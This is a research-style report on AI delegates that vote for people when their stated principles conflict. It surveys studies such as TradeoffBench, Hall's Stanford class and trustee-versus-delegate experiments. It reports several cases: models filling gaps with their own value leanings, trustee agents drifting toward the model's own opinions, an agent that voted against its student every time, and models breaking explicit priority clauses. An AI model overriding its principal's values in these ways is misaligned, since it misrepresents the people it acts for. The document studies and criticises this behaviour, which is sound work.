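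The human ratings are also direct evidence that scores on criteria don't determine which response a rater prefers overall. In 7 of the 23 pairs, raters who agreed on which response each criterion favoured preferred opposite responses overall. In 4 of those 7, raters disagreed overall despite also giving the same strength of preference on each criterion, so no model could have predicted both raters' choices from the scores alone.

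### Whose scores the delegate uses

Pan and colleagues ran two further tests without a language model, applying rules directly to people's ratings. In the first, they examined whether a delegate needs the person's own judgment of each option on each criterion or could use other people's. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, they named a winner only when no criterion counted against it, so the test required no trade-offs. They then compared the winner with the rater's overall preference.

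On 2,707 comparisons, the rule gave a winner both from the rater's own scores and from the average scores of the three other raters. With the rater's own scores, it contradicted her overall preference in 16 cases, or 0.6 per cent. With the others' average scores, it contradicted her in 780, or 28.8 per cent. When Pan and colleagues used the scores of one other rater instead, on 2,175 comparisons, the error rate was 29.9 per cent, so averaging did not cause the higher error rate. None of the 80 raters had a lower error rate with other people's scores than with their own.

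The figure of 0.6 per cent probably makes the method look better than it is. Someone who likes a response may give it higher scores on everything, so her scores would partly reflect a preference she had already formed. That would not make other people's scores more useful to her delegate, though.

A delegate's model is also an outside scorer. In another part of the study, GPT-6.1-sol scored 120 pairs on the three criteria, aiming to match one recorded rater per pair. Where the scores gave a winner and the rater had a preference, the two disagreed in 55 of 153 cases, or 36 per cent. The rate for Qwen3.8-27B was also 36 per cent. These pairs differ from those in the substitution test, so the higher rate of disagreement here may mean little, but neither model came close to reproducing the person's own scores.

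For the housing vote, this matters most for L, the loss of local control, because L is a matter of judgement, while planners supply the figures for homes and households. The delegate should ask the voter to confirm the score for L before calculating anything. The evidence about chatbot responses can't show how large the disagreement would be on a ballot measure.

### Learning trade-offs from past choices

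In the second test on human ratings, Pan and colleagues checked whether a few past choices reveal enough about a person's trade-offs to settle new conflicts. For each of the 80 raters, they took up to four of her earliest comparisons in which the criteria conflicted, 180 in all. They kept the weights that agreed with her overall choices and named a winner in later comparisons only when those weights gave a supported verdict. They did not question the raters live, so the test shows how much four answers might help if people answered as they had rated.

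The past choices settled 110 comparisons that the rule without trade-offs had left open, out of 1,478. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of the 110, and the verdict contradicted that preference in 16 of those (15 per cent). Among comparisons with no conflict, the error rate was 0.7 per cent.

Giving the method more past choices did not help. With up to eight per rater, it settled 98 comparisons and got 16 of 95 wrong. The extra choices also revealed contradictions, so that no weights fitted the choices of four raters, compared with two raters when the limit was four choices each. For those raters, the method went back to the rule without trade-offs.

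So a supported verdict can be wrong about one time in seven even when the delegate has the person's own scores. The guarantee holds only if the person adds up the criteria and keeps the same weights across comparisons, and some of these raters evidently did not. A delegate that derives a vote from four earlier answers should tell the voter that her past answers imply this vote, and invite her to disagree.

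In a third dataset, HUMAINE, people compared conversations with chatbots on four criteria and named an overall winner. Pan and colleagues declared their own trade-offs, letting each criterion have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, so three criteria always outweigh a fourth that opposes them. This settled 756 more comparisons out of 30,425. Where the rater had an overall preference, the verdict contradicted it in 3.9 per cent of the newly settled comparisons, compared with 0.9 per cent of those where no criteria conflicted.

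In favour of counting, the majority matched the rater's own verdict about 96 per cent of the time when three criteria stood against one, and about 94 per cent of the time even when the lone dissenting criterion was trust, ethics and safety. An unsupported verdict can therefore be accurate, and a developer who looked only at accuracy might see no problem. But if a person holds the lone criterion as a protected value, counting fails her in the cases she cares about most, and she cannot correct a premise that the delegate never declared.

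### How the model supplies the missing rule

TradeoffBench starts from criteria that someone wrote down. Other researchers work in the opposite direction, collecting people's choices and asking a model which principles would explain them. One such method, called Inverse Constitutional AI, produces a short list of principles known as a constitution. In their study of this approach, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a constitution "is not yet an executable decision rule". They divide the work into three jobs:

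1. A model looks at pairs of chatbot responses, with the one that people preferred marked, and proposes principles.
2. A model goes through new pairs and records, for each principle, which response it favours or that it doesn't apply.
3. An executor turns the principles into a choice between the responses.

The executor is usually a language model that reads the constitution and both responses and picks one of the responses. Clifford and colleagues compared it with simple rules that anyone can inspect. A majority vote counts the principles on each side. A priority vote follows the applicable principle that had been most accurate on earlier data. They tested all 18 combinations of three datasets and six models.

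Given the same principles, the model judge and the majority vote chose the same response 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The principles therefore determined much of the result, but more than a quarter of the choices depended on who or what applied them.

If the executor has only the housing voter's three principles and must answer yes or no, it has to draw on something else. Clifford and colleagues describe how a model judge fills the gap. It decides which principles matter for the case, gives vague wording a definite meaning, adds criteria that nobody listed and settles conflicts by its own background preferences. Its training supplies what the list lacks. If a delegate's developers cite the voter's list as the explanation for its vote, they omit the model's own judgments, which decided the vote.

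The judge's additions helped it predict what people chose. It matched the human choices 64.5 per cent of the time, against 60.7 per cent for the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues then improved the principles by discarding weak ones and rewriting others using cases where they had failed. The judge rose to 65.5 per cent and the majority vote to 64.6 per cent, so most of the judge's advantage disappeared. Agreement between the two rose to 78 per cent. The better-worded principles now expressed some of what the judge had previously added implicitly.

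Some of the disagreement may arise because the model judge, which reads the responses afresh, applies a single principle differently from the model that recorded the votes, rather than because principles conflict. Comparing the majority vote with the priority vote avoids this problem because both use the same recorded votes. They agreed on 83 per cent of choices with the original principles. In the other 17 per cent, the choice depended only on whether one counts the principles or ranks them.

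Changing the model also sometimes changed which response a principle favoured. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 80.5 per cent when a single model repeated the task. A voter whose delegate moves to a new model may therefore find that the same sentence about local control now counts for the other side. The datasets pool many people's choices, so the experiment can't show whether one person's principles would be more stable.

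### The leanings a model brings

If a model settles conflicts by its own background preferences, it matters what those preferences are. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested for them using 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o first named the main value behind each option. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, these were fulfilment and stability. The researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four broad ones, then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose an option in every dilemma without giving reasons.

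Across the forums, all three models tended to favour exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Chen and colleagues worry that this could make the advice people receive more uniform. The concern applies to delegates too. If thousands of voters leave a conflict open and their delegates share a leaning, the mistakes will all push the result the same way, whereas they would roughly cancel out if each delegate settled the conflict at random.

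None of the posts said that the person ranked connection first, so the experiment does not show that the models would override someone who did. The options also differed in their practical advantages and drawbacks, so the models may have preferred growth partly because that option looked more sensible.

A developer could at least measure and disclose a consistent leaning. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' moral choices fit any ranking. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each describing a violation of a different moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. The seven principles included loyalty, fairness and protection from physical harm. The stories had six levels of severity, and the models saw each pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices.

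In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely choices were transitive, meaning that a single ranking fitted them in all 21 pairs. Random choices would fit a ranking in fewer than 1 in 400 sets. But most of the preferences were weak. In only 8 sets did the model follow the ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent on every pair, and GPT-5.2 produced 6 of those.

The rankings also depended on which story came first. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, reversing the order changed the ranking or, where the choices didn't form a ranking, changed how they failed to form one. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the first order and the second least serious in the reverse order. People's moral choices show order effects too, but a voter is unlikely to want her delegate's choice between tenants and new homes to depend on which she typed first.

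This is compatible with the finding by Chen and colleagues that 92.5 per cent of choices stayed the same when they reversed the two options. A delegate can be fairly steady on any one conflict and still lack a stable ranking over a long list of principles. A ranking of seven principles rests on 21 pairs, and if each pair independently had a 92.5 per cent chance of staying the same, all 21 would do so only about 19 per cent of the time. In the test by Wasson and colleagues, the figure was 13 per cent.

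Averaging a model's choices hides this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm first and disloyalty last. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets of choices. A developer who published the average as the delegate's default priorities would be describing a ranking the delegate may never have followed. The test used the probabilities of the first word a model would output, with reasoning switched off. Models that reason before they answer may be more consistent, as they were on TradeoffBench.

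### Instructions that wear off

A developer might try to overcome a model's leaning by instructing it to follow the voter's priorities. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tested how long such instructions remain effective. They staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and a second model playing the user. Each conversation involved one of two trade-offs, self-direction against security or concern for everyone's welfare against personal power. Without steering, all three assistant models leaned towards self-direction and concern for everyone's welfare.

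The researchers then pushed the assistant towards one value, either with written instructions or by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In some conversations, the simulated user pushed the other way. The side that matched the model's original leaning prevailed, on average over the conversation, in 39 of 48 such contests, and it made little difference whether that side was the assistant's or the user's.

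Written instructions could fail even when both sides pushed together against the model's leaning. In one trade-off, Llama-3.1-8B moved towards personal power for the first few turns, but drifted back and favoured concern for others again by the seventh. The text stayed fluent throughout, so a reader would have had no obvious warning. Altering the activations held the direction better, but in some cases the model broke down and repeated itself.

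Liscio and colleagues measured values with a probe, a simple formula trained to estimate from a model's activations which values a text expresses. The probe was only moderately accurate, and they did not check it against human judgements of the conversations. Their assistants discussed dilemmas but never had to decide. Still, a delegate that interviews a voter for an hour should not rely on an instruction given at the start. It can store her confirmed priorities outside the conversation and reread them when it works out the vote.

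Models also break explicit priorities, and their activations can be used to partly predict when they will. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) gave models requests that set two values against each other, with a clause stating which should come first. They used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its response, to predict whether the response would violate the clause. Given one response that violated it and one that complied, their method ranked the two correctly 79 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 70 per cent for a classifier that read only the text of the request and clause. A developer with access to the model's activations could use such a signal to flag a vote for review. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and another language model judged which value each response had preserved.

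### From judged texts to votes

None of these experiments gave a model a real person's principles and a measure that person could vote on. TradeoffBench uses arithmetic tasks because a program can verify every score. Pan and colleagues warn that the benchmark's rates don't estimate how often conflicts or unsupported verdicts occur in practice. Their raters judged chatbot responses, which they could read in full, whereas a voter has to judge forecasts. Their method relies on additive weights, so these tests did not cover vetoes or other rules for protected values.

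Part of the remedy doesn't depend on how well the rates generalize. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model score each criterion and ordinary software apply the rule, with a record of any premise that someone adds. On 700 pairs of chatbot responses, this changed seven of Qwen3-8B's unsupported verdicts to "undetermined" and left its other valid verdicts unchanged. The rater had an overall preference in five of those seven cases, and the model's original guess matched it in two. The software limited the verdicts to what the scores supported, but it could not correct the scores.

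The voter can also test her delegate by asking about the same measure again after reversing the order of her principles, putting the "no" option first, or splitting one principle in two. If the recommendation changes, her principles didn't settle the vote, but they may not have settled it even if the recommendation stays the same. GPT-6.1-sol chose the same answer in both orders for 73 of the 200 conflicts in TradeoffBench, although the criteria it had been given supported none of those choices.

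## Trials of AI delegates that vote for particular people

A model that follows a rule perfectly on arithmetic tasks may still vote differently from the person it represents. The political economist Andrew Hall tested this in a 2026 class at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes how thirty undergraduates trained AI agents to vote for them and then compared the agents' votes with their own.

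### Ten shareholder proposals

Before the class met, the students read ten real shareholder proposals and answered yes or no to each. They knew only that their teachers were collecting their preferences, so they had no reason to give answers that an agent could easily predict. In class, they talked to Claude about how they vote. A program saved what each student said in a file and copied it into the instructions for that student's agent, which ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was not trained further, so the agent's only information about the student was in that text. The agent then voted on the same ten proposals.

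On average, the agents matched 62 per cent of their students' votes. Two agents matched all ten votes, so the rest averaged 58 or 59 per cent.

### Five ways to train an agent

Hall had expected the students to work through proposals and give simple answers, but they invented their own methods. One student wrote a paragraph about labour, gender and inequality, then answered about twenty questions. The questions kept returning to subjects her paragraph already covered, so she asked for ten quick ones that would be hard for her and controversial given what she had said. Claude asked about gun control and healthcare, which she hadn't mentioned. Her agent matched all ten votes.

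Another student answered a few questions and then told Claude to interview him about his values and push back on his answers, to see whether he could defend them. Claude occasionally summarised what it had learned, and he responded to the summaries. His agent also matched all ten.

One student answered only five questions, but in far more detail. He explained how to decide similar cases, which evidence to use, any exceptions and where his reasoning should not apply. His rule on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but not ESG (environmental, social and governance) proposals, which he wanted the agent to handle separately. His approach resembles using Richardson's method of narrowing a principle in advance, and it depends on his foreseeing the cases that will come up.

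One student let Claude choose all the questions. After ten, he asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on subjects he hadn't covered. Claude suggested that he wanted companies to be transparent but didn't want to restrict what they do. He had never stated this principle, but he thought it was exactly right. It would settle many conflicts, because Claude could vote for proposals that ask a company for a report and against those that tell a company to stop doing something.

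In the last method, a student had Claude read the newsletters she follows and use them to write a "constitution" for her agent. This saves time because she doesn't have to answer questions, but people also read writers they disagree with, and a reading list doesn't show what she would do when the values of two of her favourite writers conflict.

The two perfect scores went to the student who asked for hard questions and the one who asked for a debate. Hall and colleagues think these methods are probably promising, though they want repeated tests. Both methods could plausibly help with conflicts because a hard question or an objection can force someone to choose between two principles, which listing them does not. But the first student's hard questions mostly led Claude to new subjects, so broader coverage could explain her result just as well.

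### How much the scores prove

The students chose their own methods, so differences between their agents may reflect the students rather than the methods. Someone who enjoys defending his values in a debate may have unusually clear views, and his agent might have done well after any kind of interview. Hall and colleagues also give individual scores only for the two perfect agents, so other students may have asked for hard questions and still ended up with poor agents.

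They estimate that if the agents were tossing coins, the chance of two perfect scores would be about 1 in 4,600. A single coin-tossing agent matches all ten votes with probability p = 1/1,024. The chance that at least two out of n agents do so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With 22 agents, this probability is about 1 in 4,600, so perhaps only 22 agents received a score. With 30, it would be about 1 in 2,500, and chance is a poor explanation in either case.

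A coin flip is also the wrong comparison, because the average agent did better than that. If each of the thirty agents had a 62 per cent chance of matching any given vote, a particular agent would match all ten about 0.8 per cent of the time, and two or more agents would do so in about 1 class in 40. That is still unusual, but it would happen more often if some students were easier to predict. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that the two methods work better than the others.

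The average of 62 per cent is harder to attribute to luck, since it covers between 220 and 300 votes. But 50 per cent is a low standard. If a student rejected seven of the ten proposals, an agent that always voted no would match her 70 per cent of the time without any training. Hall and colleagues don't report how well such a rule would have done. They also don't report how often students would have repeated their own votes a week later, which limits how well any agent could do. They say that on many issues they weren't sure what they thought, and that it sometimes felt as if Claude was doing the thinking for them.

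A longer interview seems to help. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer spoke with about 90 American workers for 45 minutes each about their lives and their views on work. GPT-4.1 then read each transcript and predicted the person's support for three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. On average, the predictions matched 82 per cent of the positions people had given beforehand. However, the interviewer had asked about the same three subjects, including how people felt about companies preferring local applicants to foreign ones. In many cases the model probably only had to recognise an opinion the person had expressed in the interview.

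### Agents that trade votes

The following week, Hall's class put its agents into a simulated legislature. Each agent received 100 tokens and voted on the three proposals that had divided the students most. The agents could make public statements and pay one another to change their votes. Software enforced every deal. The students could read their own agent's reasoning but couldn't intervene.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two. The student said this part of the run best matched what he wanted, though Hall and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been a fluke. Another agent voted against its student's preferences every time. A third switched sides on the one proposal its student cared about most, with no clear explanation. Many agents wasted tokens on bribing others who were already going to vote their way.

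Hall and colleagues conclude that, besides its student's position on each issue, an agent needs to know what she would fight for, what she would give up to win something more important, and what she would never agree to. Almost none of the agents had this additional information.

When principles conflict within a single proposal, a delegate needs the same information about the person, namely her weights, which determine what she would give up, and her protected values, which she would never give up. On the housing voter's points, a no on the original measure is worth 10 points to her and a yes on the amended one is worth 46, so a delegate with those numbers would know to give up the no vote first. If T is a protected value, the delegate should not sell a vote against displacement for any number of tokens.

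The simulation is only suggestive, because it was run once and the agents had little at stake, since their tokens couldn't buy anything outside the game. Hall and colleagues say they don't know which of its rules mattered most.

### Hall's own delegate

Hall had already built a delegate for himself after reading that JPMorgan was replacing its human proxy advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ. Proxy advisers recommend how investors should vote on shareholder proposals, and two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, control more than 90 per cent of the market. Hall reports in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* that JPMorgan, which votes on $7 trillion of its clients' assets, had said little about how Proxy IQ would work.

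He first worked with Claude to write an overview of his views on corporate governance. He favours transparency, distrusts concentrated power and dislikes proposals that substitute ideology for evidence. He deliberately picked a difficult proposal, which asked Microsoft to report on human-rights risks in its AI systems. A new report would make the company more transparent, which is a reason to vote yes, but he would have a reason to vote no if the request is really ideological.

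The delegate, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, recommended voting no. It argued that the human-rights language hid a contested ideological question that was not the company's business. Hall was impressed and said its reasoning matched his own.

This is a rare example of a delegate facing what looks like a conflict between a real person's principles, but it is only one vote. Hall also judged the recommendation after reading it, whereas his students recorded their votes before training their agents. In describing his three views, he doesn't say whether avoiding ideology matters more to him than transparency. The delegate may have guessed his priorities correctly, or it may have decided that the report wouldn't reveal anything useful, in which case his principles didn't actually conflict. The reason Hall quotes covers only the case for voting no, so it fits both explanations. The delegate could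 have given a better answer by explaining what transparency the proposal offered and why that wasn't enough.

Hall's second system imitated an institution, ISS. He wrote instructions based on ISS's principles, such as holding boards accountable and linking executives' pay to performance, and gave them to an older model, Sonnet 4. He then compared the model's recommendations on 35 real shareholder proposals with those of ISS. With the right instructions, the two agreed on more than 90 per cent of the proposals.

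However, the agreement changed noticeably when Hall's wording emphasised "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". These phrases indicate which side a model should favour when profits conflict with the interests of workers or neighbours, so a small edit can change how much weight the model gives each side. Hall concludes that using an AI doesn't free JPMorgan from ideology, because someone still has to choose the principles that Proxy IQ follows.

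The 90 per cent figure probably makes the method look better than it is. If Hall adjusted the instructions until they worked on these 35 proposals, they might do worse on new ones. ISS is also easier to copy than a student, because it applies general policies to thousands of proposals a year and has already had to settle many of its conflicts. Hall also found that people who control a proposal's text can sometimes manipulate both kinds of delegate into changing their recommendations.

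Individual investors have so far had less choice than JPMorgan. Some fund managers let them pick from a short list of voting policies, but *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2 per cent of eligible investors did so in a Vanguard pilot. The paper proposes giving each investor an AI representative. In its example, an investor supports climate proposals except in industries where she works or has money at stake. No ready-made policy is likely to contain that exception. Her representative would tell her how it voted and why, and she could correct it. The paper does not test this proposal, so there are no results on whether the representative would apply her exception correctly.

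### Stated views or long-term interests

Scoring an agent by how often it matches a person's votes assumes that it should copy those votes. The statesman Edmund Burke rejected this view of political representatives in a 1774 speech to Bristol's voters. He argued that a representative owes voters his judgement as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he gives up that judgement to follow their opinion. In political theory, a trustee is a representative who follows his own judgement, and a delegate is one who votes as his constituents would. An AI delegate, despite the name, could act as either.

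Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters whose biographies GPT-4o wrote. Some proposals concerned contested issues, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. Others concerned five subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The researchers paired each proposal with a version that had the opposite meaning, to check whether the wording affected the result.

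To act as a delegate, a model read a voter's biography and predicted her vote. To act as a trustee, it estimated how good each vote would be for her. In one version, it scored yes and no from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later periods count. The trustee votes for whichever option has the higher total.

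The choice of α can decide the vote. Suppose a model gives a yes on the housing measure 40 points for the first five years, because of the construction, and 70 for each later period. It gives a no 60 points throughout. If α is 0, only the first period counts and no wins by 60 to 40. If α is 1, all six periods count equally and yes wins by 390 to 360. Yes wins once α exceeds about 0.71. The voter never gave the delegate a value for α or an exchange rate between homes and tenancies.

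On the contested issues, the trustees drifted towards the models' own opinions. The researchers had first asked each model for its view without mentioning any voter. GPT-4o's predictions agreed with its own view 63 per cent of the time when it acted as a delegate, but its votes agreed 83 per cent of the time when it acted as a trustee with a long-term outlook. For Claude Sonnet, the figure rose from 57 to 72 per cent. Averaged over four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The change was largest for Republicans and people on low incomes:

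| Invented voters | Delegate agrees with the model's view | Trustee agrees with the model's view |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On issues with an expert consensus, most trustees moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off, since a trustee can make better-informed decisions but brings more of the model's bias to questions of value.

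The experiment can't show that expertise caused the improvement, because every model already agreed with the experts on all five subjects. A trustee that voted for the model's own opinion would have produced the same pattern on both kinds of issue. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served them well. The four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, are now old, but the gap between the roles may persist in newer models, since it was bigger in the two larger models than in the smaller ones.

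Another problem with using this kind of trustee to resolve conflicts of principle is that it considers only the voter's welfare, while many principles are about other people. The housing voter's reason for holding T isn't fear of losing her own home. If she owns a house far from any station, displacing 300 households would barely affect her, so the trustee would give T hardly any weight and would answer a different question from hers.

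The best argument for a trustee, a delegate that uses its own judgement, is that people get facts wrong. If the voter opposes the measure because she believes that new homes raise rents, a delegate that copies her vote may work against her aims. But the delegate can correct a factual mistake without choosing her values. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), Hall argues that an AI adviser should accept people's stated values and tell them what the evidence says, even if they won't like it. When a disagreement is about values, the adviser should point out the trade-off and let the person decide. On this view, the delegate can use its own judgement about rents, but not about how to weigh new homes against a tenancy.

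Someone might still want a trustee for everything, which is fine if she chooses it knowingly. Fulay and colleagues say that designers should make any shift to a trustee explicit to users. For the housing voter, that would mean telling her that the model judged her long-term interests, which value of α it used and how the vote would differ if it had followed her stated views.

### Votes predicted from other people's choices

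In the trials described so far, a model learned about a person from what she said or from a biography. Researchers on augmented democracy have also tried predicting people's choices from those of others like them. Augmented democracy is the idea that software agents could represent citizens on individual policies, so that people need not accept a party's whole programme. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers were shown pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. They made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each.

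He trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and details such as their age, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. The best, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 77 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70 per cent.

He compared the models with a rule which assumes that left-wing volunteers always pick Lula's proposal and right-wing volunteers always pick Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right between 65 and 77 per cent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

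Choices of that last kind reveal something about priorities, because a Lula supporter who likes both proposals has to put one first. But the models had no information about each person's principles, so two women with the same age, education, location and politics would get the same prediction even if one cared most about tax evasion and the other about cheap medicine. All six models also predicted liberals better than conservatives, and people with a college education better than those without.

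The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Estimates based on the choices of only 5 per cent of the volunteers explained about 30 per cent of the variation in the proposals' actual popularity. Adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75 per cent. Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a total, but a person whose delegate gets her vote wrong is still misrepresented.

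### Advice on which party to support

Voters without a delegate can ask a chatbot which party to choose. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) studied the answers chatbots gave during Japan's 2026 lower house election. They wrote 36,300 voter profiles that varied in gender and region, and gave them to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Most profiles included a position on one of twelve issues, such as nuclear power or whether married couples may keep separate surnames. APARC, a Stanford research centre, lists the issues in *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*.

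The stated position affected the recommendations far more than anything else in the profile. It changed them by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender and region changed them by at most 7. When the position was left-wing, all five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties, such as Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held the same position on many of the issues.

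Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to what the models can read. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper on an open website, which the models often cited and sometimes classified as independent news, while Japan's major newspapers try to block AI companies' software. The citations support this explanation but don't prove it. After the election, the researchers ran newer models with and without web search, but turning off search removes every website, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the party's site.

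Whatever the cause, the models were choosing without enough information. If a voter says only that she opposes changing the constitution, the Communists fit no better than several other parties. A careful adviser would name all of them or ask about a second issue. When given no positions, GPT-5 Mini declined to recommend a party 55 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66 per cent of the time. They declined much less often when given a single position.

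The experiment couldn't test conflicts between principles because each profile contained at most one position. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) reuses the questions and counts 25 of them, covering two opposing positions on each of the twelve issues, plus one question with no position.

A German study gave a model more to work with. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took the answers of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Each had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash read these numbers and recommended a party to each person. The researchers compared its recommendations with a formula:

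Match with a party = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to experts, and w is the importance she gave the issue. A perfect match scores zero.

The formula always resolves a conflict between issues, and small differences in importance ratings can decide the result. Suppose a voter wants less immigration and strong climate policy. Party A agrees with her on immigration but is 8 points away on climate. Party B agrees with her on climate but is 7 points away on immigration. Both match her on taxes. If she rates immigration 4 and climate 5, A scores −40 and B scores −28, so the formula selects B. If she swaps the ratings, A scores −32 and B scores −35, so the formula selects A.

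Gemini agreed with the formula for 68 per cent of the voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of voters, compared with about a fifth for the formula. Most of the extra recommendations went to people for whom the formula recommended another party on the right. Atkinson and Saproza suggest several explanations, including that the AfD appears more often in the training data or that Gemini weights the issues in its own way. If the last explanation is right, Gemini was changing the weights people had given it.

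A choice that agrees with the formula may still disagree with the voter, however. Following Gemini would have brought just over half of the voters closer to their own positions on these three issues than their actual vote did, and would have taken about 12 per cent further away. But people also choose parties for reasons other than these three issues. The importance ratings have the same weakness as all such ratings, because nobody told the voters how far apart the parties were on each issue.

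### Accuracy when principles conflict

None of these studies separates votes on which a person's principles conflicted from votes on which they agreed. Their headline figures also measure different things:

| Study | What the model had to match | Result | Closest evidence about conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, Fleming and Mayhew | students' votes on ten proposals | 62% | none |
| *AI and Collective Decisions* | workers' positions on three proposals | 82% | none |
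| Hall's copy of ISS | ISS's recommendations | over 90% | wording that favours one principle changes the result |
| Gudiño-Rosero | choices between two proposals | up to 77% | 65 to 77% on pairs from one candidate |
| Atkinson and Saproza | a formula with importance ratings | 68% | mixed in with the other cases |

Hall's vote on the Microsoft proposal is the only result here from an apparent conflict within one person's principles, and one success can't establish a success rate. The heart-transplant study gives a better estimate, 80 per cent, and its test pairs were probably all conflicts. However, its participants had each answered about 40 comparisons, and they chose between tables of numbers rather than voting on a written proposal. TradeoffBench isolates conflicts, but it measures whether a model withholds a verdict, not whether it votes as a particular person would.

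Hall's class could have measured this with little extra work. When the students first voted, they could have noted which of their principles counted for and against each proposal, much as Zaller and Feldman had people list considerations on both sides. The teachers could then have scored the agents separately on proposals where a student had listed principles on both sides. If those made up three proposals in ten, a class of thirty would supply 90 such votes. A score of 62 per cent on 90 votes has a margin of error of about 10 points, just enough to distinguish it from chance. To compare hard questions with debates, the teachers would need a much larger class and would have to assign the methods at random.

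## Experiments on asking the person

If a delegate can't resolve a conflict from what it has been told, it can ask the person. Hall's students answered questions while training their agents, but the agents then voted without consulting them. Researchers have studied asking questions in other tasks, such as describing a picture or recommending a film. They have also measured how a conversation with an AI affects the priorities people report straight afterwards.

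### Rewarding useful questions

Pranav M R and colleagues, who define a good question by its value of information, trained a model to ask for what a request leaves out. They chose image generation, in which an assistant writes a description and a program turns it into a picture. The training had five steps:

1. Take a very detailed description of a photograph and split it into at least 20 details, such as the colour of a car.
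2. Hide between 1 and 15 of the details and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request.
3. Let the assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, ask one question for each hidden detail. Another model plays the user. It sees the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
4. Have the assistant write its own description from the request and the answers.
5. Check which of the hidden details the new description contains, and reward the assistant for the share it recovered.

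The reward is called recovered utility. If w is the importance of a hidden detail, and c is 1 when the final description contains it and 0 when it doesn't, then

recovered utility = (sum of w × c) / (sum of w)

Training gave every detail equal weight. The assistant attempted each request 32 times, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than average. Including a detail that anyone could guess from the request therefore did little to raise an attempt above the average, because most attempts included it.

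Training taught the assistant to ask better questions, but its guesses did not improve. With a simulated user who answered every question, it recovered 28 per cent of the hidden details before training and 78 per cent afterwards. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 15 per cent before training and 14 per cent afterwards.

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant on 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The program made the image only at the end. Each person did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, in random order.

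| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The gains are improvements in a similarity score (maximum 1) over what the person's first request would have produced. They are small, but about twice as large with the trained assistant. People answered fewer questions with it, although each one took more reading and a longer reply. The trained assistant also seems to have asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and people hedged less in their answers.

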